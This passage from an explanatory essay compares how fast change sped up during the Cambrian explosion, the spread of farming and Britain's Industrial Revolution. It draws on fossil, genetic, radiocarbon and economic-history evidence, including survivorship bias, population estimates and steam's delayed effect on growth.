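Fossils reported in April 2026 also moved the start of the episode back. *The dawn of the Phanerozoic*, by Li, Wei and colleagues in *Science*, describes animals from the Jiangchuan Biota, a fossil site in south-west China. The site has yielded more than 700 specimens between 554 and 539 million years old, according to the University of Oxford's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals*. They include typical Ediacaran animals alongside worm-like bilaterians, probable comb jellies and distant relatives of starfish.

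The starfish relatives have the widest implications because they are the oldest known fossils of deuterostomes, the half of the bilaterian tree that also includes vertebrates. The lineage leading to vertebrates must already have split from theirs. Previously, only tracks had suggested that animals this complex lived in the Ediacaran. As recently as 2020, Budd and Mann wrote that no one had found an indisputable body fossil of a modern type of bilaterian from before the Cambrian.

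Jonathan Antcliffe of the University of Lausanne questioned whether there is enough evidence to call the fossils complex animals, but most of the experts the Associated Press contacted thought there was (Borenstein 2026, *Newly discovered fossils give scientists first look*). The fossils are thin films of carbon, which can show guts and mouthparts but are rare in rocks of this age, so similar animals may have lived elsewhere without leaving fossils.

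If the identifications are correct, complex animals appeared at least 4 million years earlier than the fossil record had shown, which lowers the average rate of change needed to produce them. The new date also narrows the gap between fossil dates and molecular clock estimates, though it is still much later than the oldest of those estimates.

### Why surviving groups seem to start fast

Even if the rate of evolution never changed, the groups that survive today would tend to show an early burst. Budd and Mann call this the push of the past in *History is written by the victors* (2018). A new group starts as a single species, so one early extinction would end it. The groups that survived are mostly those that happened to split into several species quickly. Similarly, if a thousand gamblers each start with one chip, nearly all of those still playing at midnight will have won their first few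 bets, even though the odds never changed.

Budd and Mann model this with two constants. Every species has a fixed rate λ of splitting in two and a fixed rate μ of dying out. For groups that survive, the expected rate of diversification at the start is

initial rate = (2 − s) × λ

where s is the probability that a lineage survives to the present. Over hundreds of millions of years s is close to zero, so the initial rate is about 2λ. The long-run rate is only λ − μ.

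In the main example, the speciation rate λ is 0.5107 and the extinction rate μ is 0.5 per species per million years, so the long-run growth rate is 0.0107, or about 1% per million years. Half of all groups with these rates die out within 2 million years, and only 2.1% last for 500 million. A group that grew steadily at the long-run rate would have about 210 species after 500 million years. The example assumes a surviving group with 10,000 species, whose expected initial growth rate is about 1, roughly 100 times the long-run rate. A palaeontologist who studied only this group would see an explosion followed by a long slowdown, even though λ and μ never changed.

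Large groups add a second bias, because a group that ends up ten times larger than expected will usually have gained surviving lineages about ten times faster than normal at the start. *Trees of Unusual Size* makes the same point about early bursts in large family trees. Arthropods are by far the largest group of their age, and in 2018 Budd and Mann noted that the early rates in Lee and colleagues' arthropod tree closely matched this prediction. The rates began at about ten times normal and slowed after some 17 lineages.

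By 2020 they were less sure of the match. Each early lineage in an unusually large group splits only about 10% more often than one in an ordinary group, so the lineage's anatomy and genes should not change much faster. They left three explanations open. Arthropods may be older than their fossils suggest, the software may assign changes to the wrong branches, or some unknown process may really link evolutionary change to the formation of new lineages.

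The same argument applies to trilobites. Paterson and colleagues' clock placed their origin in roughly the first 10 million years of the Cambrian, well before the oldest trilobite fossils. Holmes and Budd (2022), in *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution*, reply that this history without fossils would require eleven lineages to have evolved calcified skeletons separately. They think it more likely that trilobites originated close to 521 million years ago and diversified very quickly at first, as expected of a successful group. When Paterson and colleagues set the origin at 522 million years ago, their model required higher rates at the base of the tree, but later rates stayed much the same.

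Budd and Jackson (2016), in *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian*, think that animals probably did evolve rapidly then, but that the survivors are a biased sample. If so, groups that died out should have changed more slowly at the start than the survivors, which they propose as a test. There are enough extinct groups for this bias to matter. Zhuravlev and Wood (2018), in *The two phases of the Cambrian Explosion*, counted 430 species of shelled animals from Siberia and assigned 354 of them to probable extinct side branches. An extinction about 513 million years ago devastated these branches. Until someone tests this across many groups, it is unclear how much of a fourfold or tenfold speed-up reflects faster evolution in general.

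### The proposed causes, and whether any is a feedback loop

Oxygen is the most familiar explanation. Charles Marshall of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that oxygen probably had to build up, and genetic changes had to accumulate, before complex animals could spread. More oxygen would have removed an obstacle, but that alone would not make evolution keep accelerating. Kröger and colleagues argue that in the later Cambrian, poorly oxygenated water repeatedly spread over shallow seas, disrupting habitats and probably contributing to the rapid turnover of genera.

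A second explanation is gene regulation, in which some genes switch others on and off as an embryo grows. Guo and colleagues tested several explanations by sorting their characters into overlapping categories. The 564 characters related to development and reproduction were the first to evolve faster, in the Ediacaran, as one would expect if new ways of building bodies came before new bodies. Some biologists add that development was flexible at first and became rigid later, which would also explain why rates fell. Budd and Jackson object that nobody has published a family tree showing how such constraints evolved. They also note that the discovery that phyla share many developmental genes has made researchers less inclined to treat the origin of those genes as the trigger.

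Predation and burrowing involve the animals themselves. Predators select for prey with better defences, which in turn select for better predators, and burrowers churn up the sea floor that other organisms live on. In Guo and colleagues' results, traits for feeding and movement changed fastest around the end of the Ediacaran, before large-scale burrowing began in the Cambrian. Burrowing is therefore a poor explanation for the earlier rise in rates. It could still have contributed to later diversity, since animals had to evolve the equipment for digging before they could transform the sea floor.

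The most like a feedback loop of these processes is what biologists call niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings in ways that create opportunities for others. For example, burrowers carry oxygen into the mud, which lets more kinds of animals live there, and some of those may burrow too. Technology has a similar loop when inventions help people make further inventions.

The resemblance is limited, because an arms race changes which traits are useful but does not obviously make animals reproduce faster or produce more useful mutations. Ecological opportunities also run out, and many biologists think the explosion slowed because animals had filled the available niches. If diversity had sped up its own growth, as hyperbolic growth requires, each genus should have produced new genera at a higher rate as genera multiplied. In Kröger and colleagues' data, that rate was lower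 in the Ordovician than in the Cambrian, although there were far more genera. Budd and Mann show that survivorship alone can produce a similar negative relation between diversity and the rate of new genera, so the pattern does not prove that niches had filled up, but it does not support a self-accelerating loop either. Frankie Dunn, one of the palaeontologists who described the Jiangchuan fossils, considers it an open question whether feedbacks were involved and whether Ediacaran life made an explosion inevitable.

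### A modest factor over a very long time

The estimates of the speed-up differ mainly in what they measure.

| Source | Quantity | Factor | Period of fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Anatomy and development, animals generally | About 10 times background | Tens of millions of years, peaking near the start of the Cambrian |
| Guo and colleagues | 203 genes, fastest branch | 2.1 times the tree's average | Peak in the middle Ediacaran on the main timescale |
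| Lee and colleagues | Arthropod anatomy | About 4 times later rates | 20 to 30 million years |
| Lee and colleagues | Arthropod genes | About 5.5 times later rates | 20 to 30 million years |
| Paterson and colleagues | Trilobite anatomy | About 1, a steady rate | None after 521 million years ago |

Evolution sped up by a factor of 4 to 10 during the Cambrian explosion, far below the factor of 365 that "years into days" implies. The acceleration had large effects because it lasted twenty million years, which is about 100,000 times the length of the industrial era so far.

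The faster rates did not last. Trilobites were evolving at close to the later normal rate by 521 million years ago, and the rate at which new genera appeared fell at the end of the Cambrian. Both findings come from fossils, so they do not depend on the slowdown in Guo and colleagues' tree, which they themselves distrust. Part of the decline may be the return to average that survivorship predicts. An economy that followed the same course would grow several times faster for a while and then slow to roughly its earlier rate.

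## The agricultural revolution: what population estimates show

Of the three accelerations, the adoption of farming is the earliest that researchers measure by human population. Economists usually estimate that the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, when farming was beginning, and about 170 million in AD 1. No country held a modern census until the late eighteenth century, so earlier figures are inferred from bones, DNA, charcoal and the judgement of historians. Depending on the evidence they use, researchers find that farming raised the long-run growth rate a hundredfold, fivefold or not at all.

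### Estimating a population without a census

Many long-run population series derive from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), in which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones drew a population curve for each country or region. They used censuses where these existed and estimates elsewhere, so their world total for ancient times is a sum of regional guesses. Other datasets agree with it partly because they use its figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps and relied on it heavily for everything before 1500.

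DeLong used a population series from the economist Michael Kremer. Hanson (2000) explains that for dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer took three estimates from the ecologist Edward Deevey: 125,000 people in one million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.3 million in 25,000 BC. Hanson replaced these with more recent estimates.

Geneticists infer past populations from the DNA of living people. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child almost unchanged, so the differences between two people's copies show roughly how long ago they shared a maternal ancestor. When a population grows, more women leave lasting lines of daughters, so the family tree has many branches from that time. Geneticists use this pattern to estimate effective population size, which reflects how many people passed on their genes, not the total population. The dates depend on an assumed mutation rate, and migration can look like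 growth. *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* (Hawks, 2011) warns that the DNA of today's Europeans partly records what happened in West Asia 10,000 years ago.

Skeletons give evidence about birth rates. The usual measure is the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 among all those aged 5 and over in a cemetery. It leaves out younger children because their bones are often missing. Where women have more children, a larger share of the dead are young, so the measure follows the birth rate closely. But population growth also depends on the death rate, which it doesn't measure. Samples are also small, and a cemetery may have filled up over centuries.

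Radiocarbon dates are far more plentiful. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and nutshell to date. Each date is uncertain, so researchers spread it over a range of calendar years and add the ranges together. They use the height of the resulting curve to estimate relative population. Old material is more likely to have decayed, which makes early populations look too small unless researchers correct for it. The conversion to calendar years can also create false peaks. The method normally gives a foragers' camp the same weight as a farming village, although the village probably held more people.

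### From people to world product

World product is population multiplied by income per person, but there are no income figures for most of history. DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, derived income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. DeLong assumed the same relation held earlier, as it would in a Malthusian economy.

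Around 3000 BC, for instance, population was growing by about 0.07% a year. He assigns about $340 a person to a population that barely grows and adds about $80 for this growth rate, giving $420 a person. Multiplying that by 14 million people gives a world product of $5.9 billion.

DeLong's preferred series then divides all incomes before 1800 by almost four, to allow for goods that did not yet exist. This makes modern growth much larger but does not change ancient growth rates, because it lowers incomes in 10,000 BC and AD 1 by the same proportion. Another version holds income per person constant before 1500. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, world product grows 50-fold in the preferred series and 42-fold, the same as population, in the constant-income version.

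DeLong has acknowledged that he had little evidence for ancient incomes. In a reprint with added comments, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), he wrote that economists lacking data can "make data up out of thin air" by inferring poverty from slow population growth. He supported the inference with skeletons showing that men in farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches among the foragers before them. But these heights also suggest that foragers ate better than farmers, which conflicts with his series, where income per person rises by about a fifth between 10,000 BC and 3000 BC. His formula makes foragers poorer than farmers because their population grew more slowly. In his course notes *WEEK 2* (2026), DeLong still describes his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

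### The average and what it hides

From 4 million to 170 million is a 42.5-fold increase, or 5.4 doublings. Spread over 10,000 years, that is one doubling about every 1,850 years:

growth rate = ln(170 / 4) / 10,000 = 0.037% a year

At this rate, a village of 1,000 people gains about one person every two and a half years. Errors in the population totals change the average fairly little, because they are spread over 10,000 years. The rate is 0.044% a year if the population in 10,000 BC was 2 million, and 0.031% if it was 8 million.

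The timing is much less secure. These are the growth rates in the population series that DeLong used:

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 10,000 BC | 3.3 to 4 | 0.0012% | 58,000 years |
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.0045% | 15,500 years |
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.058% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 570 years |
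| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.044% | 1,560 years |

On these figures, growth hardly changed for the first 5,000 years of farming and then became about 13 times faster. But DeLong found serious disagreement about one date, 5000 BC, for which one authority, Blaxter, put the population about eight times higher. If 40 million people were alive then and the other figures are right, growth accelerated at the very beginning of farming, to 0.046% a year, and slowed to 0.029% after 5000 BC.

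### Evidence that farming raised growth

In *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition* (2008), Bocquet-Appel compared 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere, dating each relative to the arrival of farming in its area. Over about 1,000 years, the proportion of young skeletons rose from 20% to 30%. He estimates that the birth rate rose from about 40 to 53 per 1,000 people a year. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), he put the increase at about two births per woman. He argues that settled women could conceive again sooner after a birth because they spent less energy on walking and carrying children and ate more high-calorie food such as grain.

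If the birth rate had climbed steadily by 13 per 1,000 over those 1,000 years while the death rate stayed the same, the population would have grown about 600-fold, which is impossible. Bocquet-Appel therefore infers that deaths soon rose too, probably because crowded villages had dirty water and new infections. By his estimate, life expectancy at birth fell from about 25 years to 18. Net growth was probably only 0.1 to 0.2% a year. The rise in deaths comes from a model, since the cemeteries show only the rise in births.

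Some genetic evidence also links population growth to farming. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) analysed 425 mitochondrial genomes and, as Hawks recounts, found that the population of West Africa expanded sharply about 4,600 years ago, close to when farming began there. Southern African hunter-gatherers showed no growth over the past 20,000 years. Gignoux and colleagues estimated that populations in several regions grew about five times faster with farming than during earlier hunter-gatherer expansions.

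Other geneticists date the main growth to before farming. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2011) reached that conclusion for East Asia in *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* (the Neolithic is the age of the first farmers). *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion*, a study of DNA inherited from both parents, found moderate growth among the ancestors of both African foragers and African farmers. That growth began less than 50,000 years ago but well before anyone farmed. If both results are right, farming may have sped up an expansion that was already under way.

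In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) compared evidence from 101 cemeteries with 8,023 radiocarbon dates. The typical proportion of young skeletons rose from 16% among the last foragers to 27% among farmers, and the signs of growth lasted about 720 years after farming arrived. The trends they fitted to the radiocarbon dates imply growth of about 0.012% a year for foragers before farming and 0.092% for farmers, a ratio of 7.5. The farmers' rate probably overstates population growth. Farming sites start from almost nothing in any region, so part of their increase came from replacing foragers.

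### Evidence for one rate among foragers and farmers

The most direct challenge comes from Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. They summed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and found that the population grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. An earlier study had found the same rate, within the margin of error, in European societies that were farming or starting to farm. Estimates of world population that do not use radiocarbon gave 0.043%. Zahid and colleagues conclude that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, set the long-run rate.

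Differences in settlement size weaken this comparison. Downey and colleagues estimate that a European farming settlement represents two to eight times as many people as a foragers' camp, and an unweighted radiocarbon curve does not account for that difference. A fourfold undercount spread over 4,000 years would lower the estimated annual growth rate by 0.035 percentage points, nearly as much as the entire rate Zahid and colleagues measured.

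Growth of 0.04% a year also can't have been normal for most of human existence. At that rate, a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC would have been only two people in about 46,000 BC, but our species is around 200,000 years old. Growth must have sped up at some point even if Zahid and colleagues are right, but the cause could be the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age.

In some places, population grew before farming began. Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel of the University of Utah used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct the population of eastern North America. The population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before people there domesticated plants, according to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016).

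Early farming populations also shrank. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes how populations consistently rose after the first farmers arrived in a region, then fell within a few hundred years. More booms and busts followed, though the overall trend was upward. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) adds pollen evidence that forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it would if people had abandoned fields and pastures. Pollen records from southern Sweden, Denmark and northern Germany show similar regrowth.

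Not everyone accepts that there was a general collapse. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019), which estimates population from settlement evidence, finds that populations in central Europe and southern Scandinavia rose without a steep fall afterwards. It dates a major increase to the late fourth and early third millennia BC, when pollen evidence suggests farmers were leaving the land.

Foragers also went through such cycles. In *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, Wirtz, Antunes and colleagues (2024) combined 178,833 radiocarbon dates from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago. On all six inhabited continents, including Australia, where people foraged, population growth and decline alternated in cycles of about four to eight centuries. In Europe, growth coincided with periods of stable climate. The cycles also matched changes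 in the sun's activity. Because that activity affects radiocarbon production, the dating method could have created the match, but Wirtz and colleagues tested this and ruled it out. A growth rate measured over a few centuries of early farming may therefore cover only the growth phase of a cycle.

### Why living foragers seem to grow so fast

Foragers studied in the twentieth century grew much faster than any of these averages. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, list 0.26% a year for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa, 1.4% for the Agta of the Philippines, 1.6% for the Hadza of Tanzania and 2% for the Ache of Paraguay. Most prehistoric estimates fall between 0.04% and 0.3%. At even 1% a year, 100 foragers would have more than a billion descendants within 2,000 years. Anthropologists call the gap between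 recent and prehistoric growth rates the forager population paradox.

Tax records suggest that modern medicine and the end of local warfare do not explain the high rates. Officials in northern Norway and Finland recorded Sámi taxpayers from the 1550s, when the Sámi still lived mainly by hunting and gathering. Their numbers grew by 1 to 3% a year in good periods and then crashed. One crash followed raids in a war between Russia and Sweden. Another, between 1645 and 1655, came after rapid growth, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game.

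Such swings cancel out over time. A band that grows by 1.5% a year for 60 years becomes about two and a half times as large, and if it then loses 60% of its members, it returns to about its original size. To test whether archaeologists could detect such swings, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 radiocarbon dates from it, and summed them in the usual way. The summed curve did not show the swings. It grew by 0.1% a year over the whole period, close to the 0.07% at which the simulated environment became more productive.

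Anthropologists' estimates therefore measure births and deaths over a few decades, while radiocarbon curves follow the average number of people the land could support. This difference also weakens Zahid and colleagues' argument that some mechanism must have kept foragers' births and deaths finely balanced for thousands of years. They calculated that foragers needed 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 would have doubled the rate. But if 0.04% is the rate at which the land's capacity rose, births and deaths could have been far out of balance in any given decade.

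### A higher ceiling or a faster rate

Farming could have raised the number of people that the land can support without permanently raising the growth rate. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, write a population's growth rate as

growth rate = r − S × p / K

Here p is the population, r is the fastest rate at which it can grow, K is the productivity of its resources, and S is the burden of living in larger groups. Growth stops when p reaches its ceiling, rK/S. Doubling K doubles the ceiling but leaves r unchanged.

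Suppose that 1,000 foragers live at their ceiling, that r is 2% a year, and that farming raises the ceiling to 10,000. Growth jumps from zero to 1.8% a year. It slows to 1% when the population reaches 5,000 and to 0.2% when it reaches 9,000, after about 220 years, and then falls almost to zero. An archaeologist who averaged this single tenfold burst of growth over 1,000 years would report 0.23% a year, while averaging it over 5,000 years would give 0.046%.

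A population can keep growing only if its ceiling keeps rising. In Freeman and colleagues' model, people respond to worsening conditions by adopting another innovation, which brings another burst of growth. Both foragers and farmers can do this. The model does not determine whether farmers raised their ceilings more often than foragers had.

World population totals can't easily show whether farming raised the growth rate lastingly or caused a series of local bursts. Population grew by about 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1, but farming reached one region after another during those millennia, so local bursts could have produced much of that steady rise. Irrigation, ploughs and better crops also increased the number of people the land could support, so the spread of farming alone doesn't explain the growth.

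### How large the speed-up was, and how long it took

| Comparison | Earlier or forager rate | Farming-era rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahid and colleagues, foragers and farmers after the ice age | 0.041% | About the same | About 1 |
| Gignoux and colleagues, genetic estimates | Not a headcount | Not a headcount | About 5 |
| Downey and colleagues, European radiocarbon trends | 0.012% | 0.092% | 7.5 |
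| World population, 25,000 to 10,000 BC against 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.0012% | 0.037% | About 30 |
| World population, one million to 10,000 BC against 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.00035% | 0.037% | About 110 |

The largest factor is the least reliable. It compares the average growth rate over 990,000 years with the average over 10,000, and the earlier rate depends on Deevey's figures. The factor of 30 compares periods of more similar length, but it also depends on one of his guesses. If only half as many people were alive in 25,000 BC as he thought, the factor falls to about 6. A factor of 1 to 30 is defensible for the change in long-run growth, and the direct archaeological and genetic comparisons fall in the lower part of that range. None of these comparisons shows how much of the change farming caused.

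The transition was slow by modern standards. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) reports that people in the Levant were systematically gathering wild grain from around 20,000 years ago. Farming began there 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, and people elsewhere domesticated other plants and animals independently over the following millennia. Farmers took about 4,000 years to spread across Europe, from roughly 7000 to 3000 BC.

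In any one region, the change could be much faster. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, fitted a model of two competing populations to radiocarbon dates from three places. Farmers outnumbered foragers after about 175 years in eastern Iberia, 417 on the Japanese island of Kyushu and 458 in Denmark. The model's higher growth rate for farmers is weak evidence for a speed-up, because it counts arriving migrants as growth and because the researchers limited foragers' growth to at most 2.2% a year and farmers' to at least 1.5%.

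Even fast local takeovers could follow long delays. Farming stopped at Denmark's southern edge for more than a thousand years before it moved north. In Hanson's curves, farming overtook hunting worldwide about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, after the first crops.

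## The industrial revolution: how fast output and productivity rose

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Machines took over cotton spinning, ironmasters switched from charcoal to coke, and coal-burning steam engines began to replace horses, wind and water. For this acceleration, unlike the earlier ones, historians can estimate income per person directly as well as population. They can also estimate productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour, capital and land. Their estimates of British growth in this period are now much lower than those made in the 1960s.

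### Rebuilding national output

Britain had no official national accounts until the 1940s, so historians reconstruct the earlier figures. Some add up each year's wages, rents and profits and divide the total by a price index to remove inflation. Others estimate output from volume indicators, such as the size of the harvest, the tonnage of iron or the amount of raw cotton that mills used. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) combined such indicators for agriculture, industry and services into the first annual series for Great Britain from 1700 to 1870. They weighted each sector by its value added, which is the value of its output minus what it bought from other sectors. To express the series in pounds, they projected an estimate for 1841 backwards and forwards.

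The choice of weights can greatly change measured growth. Suppose an economy produces 10 bolts of cloth and 90 sacks of grain, each worth £1. Cloth output then rises tenfold while its price falls by 80%, and grain output rises by half at the same price. At the old prices, total output has grown from £100 to £235, or 135%. At the new prices, it has grown from £92 to £155, or 68%. Both calculations are correct, but the old prices give more weight to cloth, which has since become cheaper.

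Cotton distorted the older estimates of British growth in this way. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, whose 1962 book supplied the standard figures, apparently weighted the textile industries by their value in 1801. Cotton prices then fell so far that by 1841 cotton made up about three-quarters of Deane and Cole's textile index, but only about 40% of the value added by the textile industries.

Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by about 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. That is about 7% a year for cotton and roughly 1% to 2.5% a year for most of the others. But an industry adds to national growth only in proportion to its size. If cotton is 3% of the economy and grows at 7% a year while everything else grows at 1%, the whole economy grows at about 1.2%. Cotton's share of the economy rose, but falling prices limited the increase. Most people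 still worked in farming, services and trades such as baking, brewing and leatherwork, where methods changed slowly.

### How the estimates of British growth came down

In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley separately concluded that the older growth figures were too high. They gave the fast-growing industries less weight and found that Britain was already richer in the mid-eighteenth century than Deane and Cole had thought, which meant it had grown less in the decades that followed.

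*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) brought the revisions together. Deane and Cole had also adjusted for inflation with an unsuitable price index, which overstated growth in the early nineteenth century. With newer figures for output and hours worked, estimated total factor productivity growth between 1801 and 1830 falls from 1.3% a year to 0.19%, or from 47% to 6% over thirty years.

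These figures are still sensitive to assumptions about farming. If farm output grew slowly, agriculture must have been a larger part of the economy in 1760, and the fast-growing industries a smaller part. Crafts and Harley's estimates imply that income per person rose by 65% between 1760 and 1860. Removing the agricultural revolution from the calculation cuts that to 31%. Historians later found that more people had worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than they had assumed. Crafts concluded that industrial output per worker had therefore grown faster than the estimates of the 1980s implied, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. His review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), describes a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off.

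Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *English Economic Growth*, extended the annual estimates back to 1270, for England alone until 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards. They found that English income per person grew by an average of 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, which would double it in about 350 years. Most of that growth came during the Black Death and in the second half of the seventeenth century. They estimated that British income per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which would double it in about 145 years. That growth rate is close to the estimates of Crafts and Harley.

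Daily wages show no such long-run rise before industrialisation. Broadberry and colleagues suggest that people may have worked more days each year, which would raise annual output per person without raising the daily wage. They also doubt that the sharp rise and fall of wages in the late Middle Ages was typical of the whole population.

### Separating technology from plague

A rise in income per person does not have to come from better technology. When the Black Death killed a large part of the English population, the survivors had more land each, so they produced and earned more with the same tools. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, removed this effect to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model treats the wage as the value of what one more worker adds to output:

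wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

Here A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, and L is the number of workers. The exponent α sets how steeply wages fall as more people work the same land. Given records of wages and population, only α and A are unknown.

The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to estimate α, because it changed the population suddenly and for non-economic reasons. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a new law was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They estimated α at about 0.7. At that value, halving the workforce would raise wages by about 62% with no change in technology.

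English wages and population moved along this curve for three centuries. Wages rose as repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, then fell as the population recovered. In the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, population and wages began to rise together, which is possible under the formula only if A is rising.

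Productivity most likely began growing around 1600, though the simple model gives a 27% chance that growth began after 1680. The Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament, therefore probably came too late to be the cause, although some economists credit it with starting growth. Bouscasse and colleagues point instead to earlier developments such as printing, wider literacy, overseas trade and the sale of monastic land.

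How much growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution depends on how the model treats land.

| Model | Productivity growth per decade, about 1600 to 1800 | Productivity growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version because coal made the economy much less dependent on land. Before coal, nearly all energy came from land, as pasture for horses, food for workers and wood for fires. Coal use in England and Wales rose about twentyfold between 1700 and 1850, while energy from all other sources less than doubled. Because land mattered less, extra workers pushed wages down less than before. In the model, less productivity growth is then enough to explain how wages and population could rise together.

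The figure of 5% per decade leaves out much of the steam engine's effect. For a comparison with other technological accelerations, the version with capital but constant land is arguably the better one to use, since replacing land with coal was a result of new technology. Growth sped up about fivefold in that version and two and a half times in the preferred one. The preferred estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 1% to 4% before the speed-up and 3% to 8% after it. None of the versions can be used to date the acceleration, because the researchers fixed the second break at 1810 in advance.

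Gregory Clark estimated from wages, rents and returns on capital that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues, who used Clark's wage data, estimate that productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the disagreement to an error that created a false drop in the 1540s in Clark's better-known 2010 series.

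Between 1730 and 1800, real wages in England fell slightly even though productivity was rising. Rapid population growth is enough to explain this in their model, without Friedrich Engels's claim that employers kept the gains. More workers on the same land held wages down, and much of the early growth in output went to feeding more people, as it would in a Malthusian economy.

### Steam and the eighty-year delay

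James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate when steam affected the British economy as a whole. The method divides the growth of output into the parts that come from more capital and more labour, and treats whatever is left as growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

output growth = s × capital growth + (1 − s) × labour growth + TFP growth

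Here s is capital's share of national income. Crafts applied the same idea to steam alone, adding the effect of having more engines to the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the lower cost saved nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

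Crafts reports that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to Britain's growth between 1760 and 1830. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines were still only about 1.5% of the country's capital. Inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, so those machines cannot be credited to steam either. Steam's effect on growth peaked between 1850 and 1875, about 80 years after Watt's patent.

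The delay was long because early engines were expensive to run. Watt's engine burned less than half as much coal for the same power as the Newcomen engines before it, but water power was still cheaper in many places. High-pressure engines cut coal use by another 60%, but they needed stronger boilers, and textile mills could not run them economically until the 1840s. Railways spread faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the network was worth 30% of a year's national output. Even in 1870, almost half of all stationary steam power was in mines and cotton mills, and farms and most services hardly used it.

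Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, such as factories moving closer together once they no longer needed a river. He thinks these mattered mainly after 1850. If so, including them would make the late peak more pronounced. Growth accounting also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else. But it does show that a famous invention can have almost no visible effect on national output for two generations. Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to its main effect on American growth. Computers affected growth sooner still, and contributed more to annual American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990 than steam ever did in Britain.

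### Growth since the nineteenth century

British productivity growth has since risen and fallen, peaking in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. According to Crafts, output per hour worked grew by 2.06% a year between 1856 and 1873, 1.18% between 1873 and 1899, and 3.74% between 1950 and 1973. Growth then slowed, and at the end of 2018 output per hour was only 2% above its 2007 peak.

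The United States, which replaced Britain as the leading economy, has grown more steadily. Its income per person has risen by close to 2% a year since about 1870, doubling roughly every 35 years as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers spread. Economists usually treat this growth as exponential and expect productivity to grow in the same way, with each improvement making the next one proportionally larger.

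Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity grows by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. If total factor productivity in the United States is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of about 2.5% a year at first, but only about half as much once productivity had doubled. On this view, American productivity growth has slowed because the same amount is added to a larger total each year. Income per person can still rise by growing amounts, because higher productivity makes it worth investing in more capital per worker, which raises output further.

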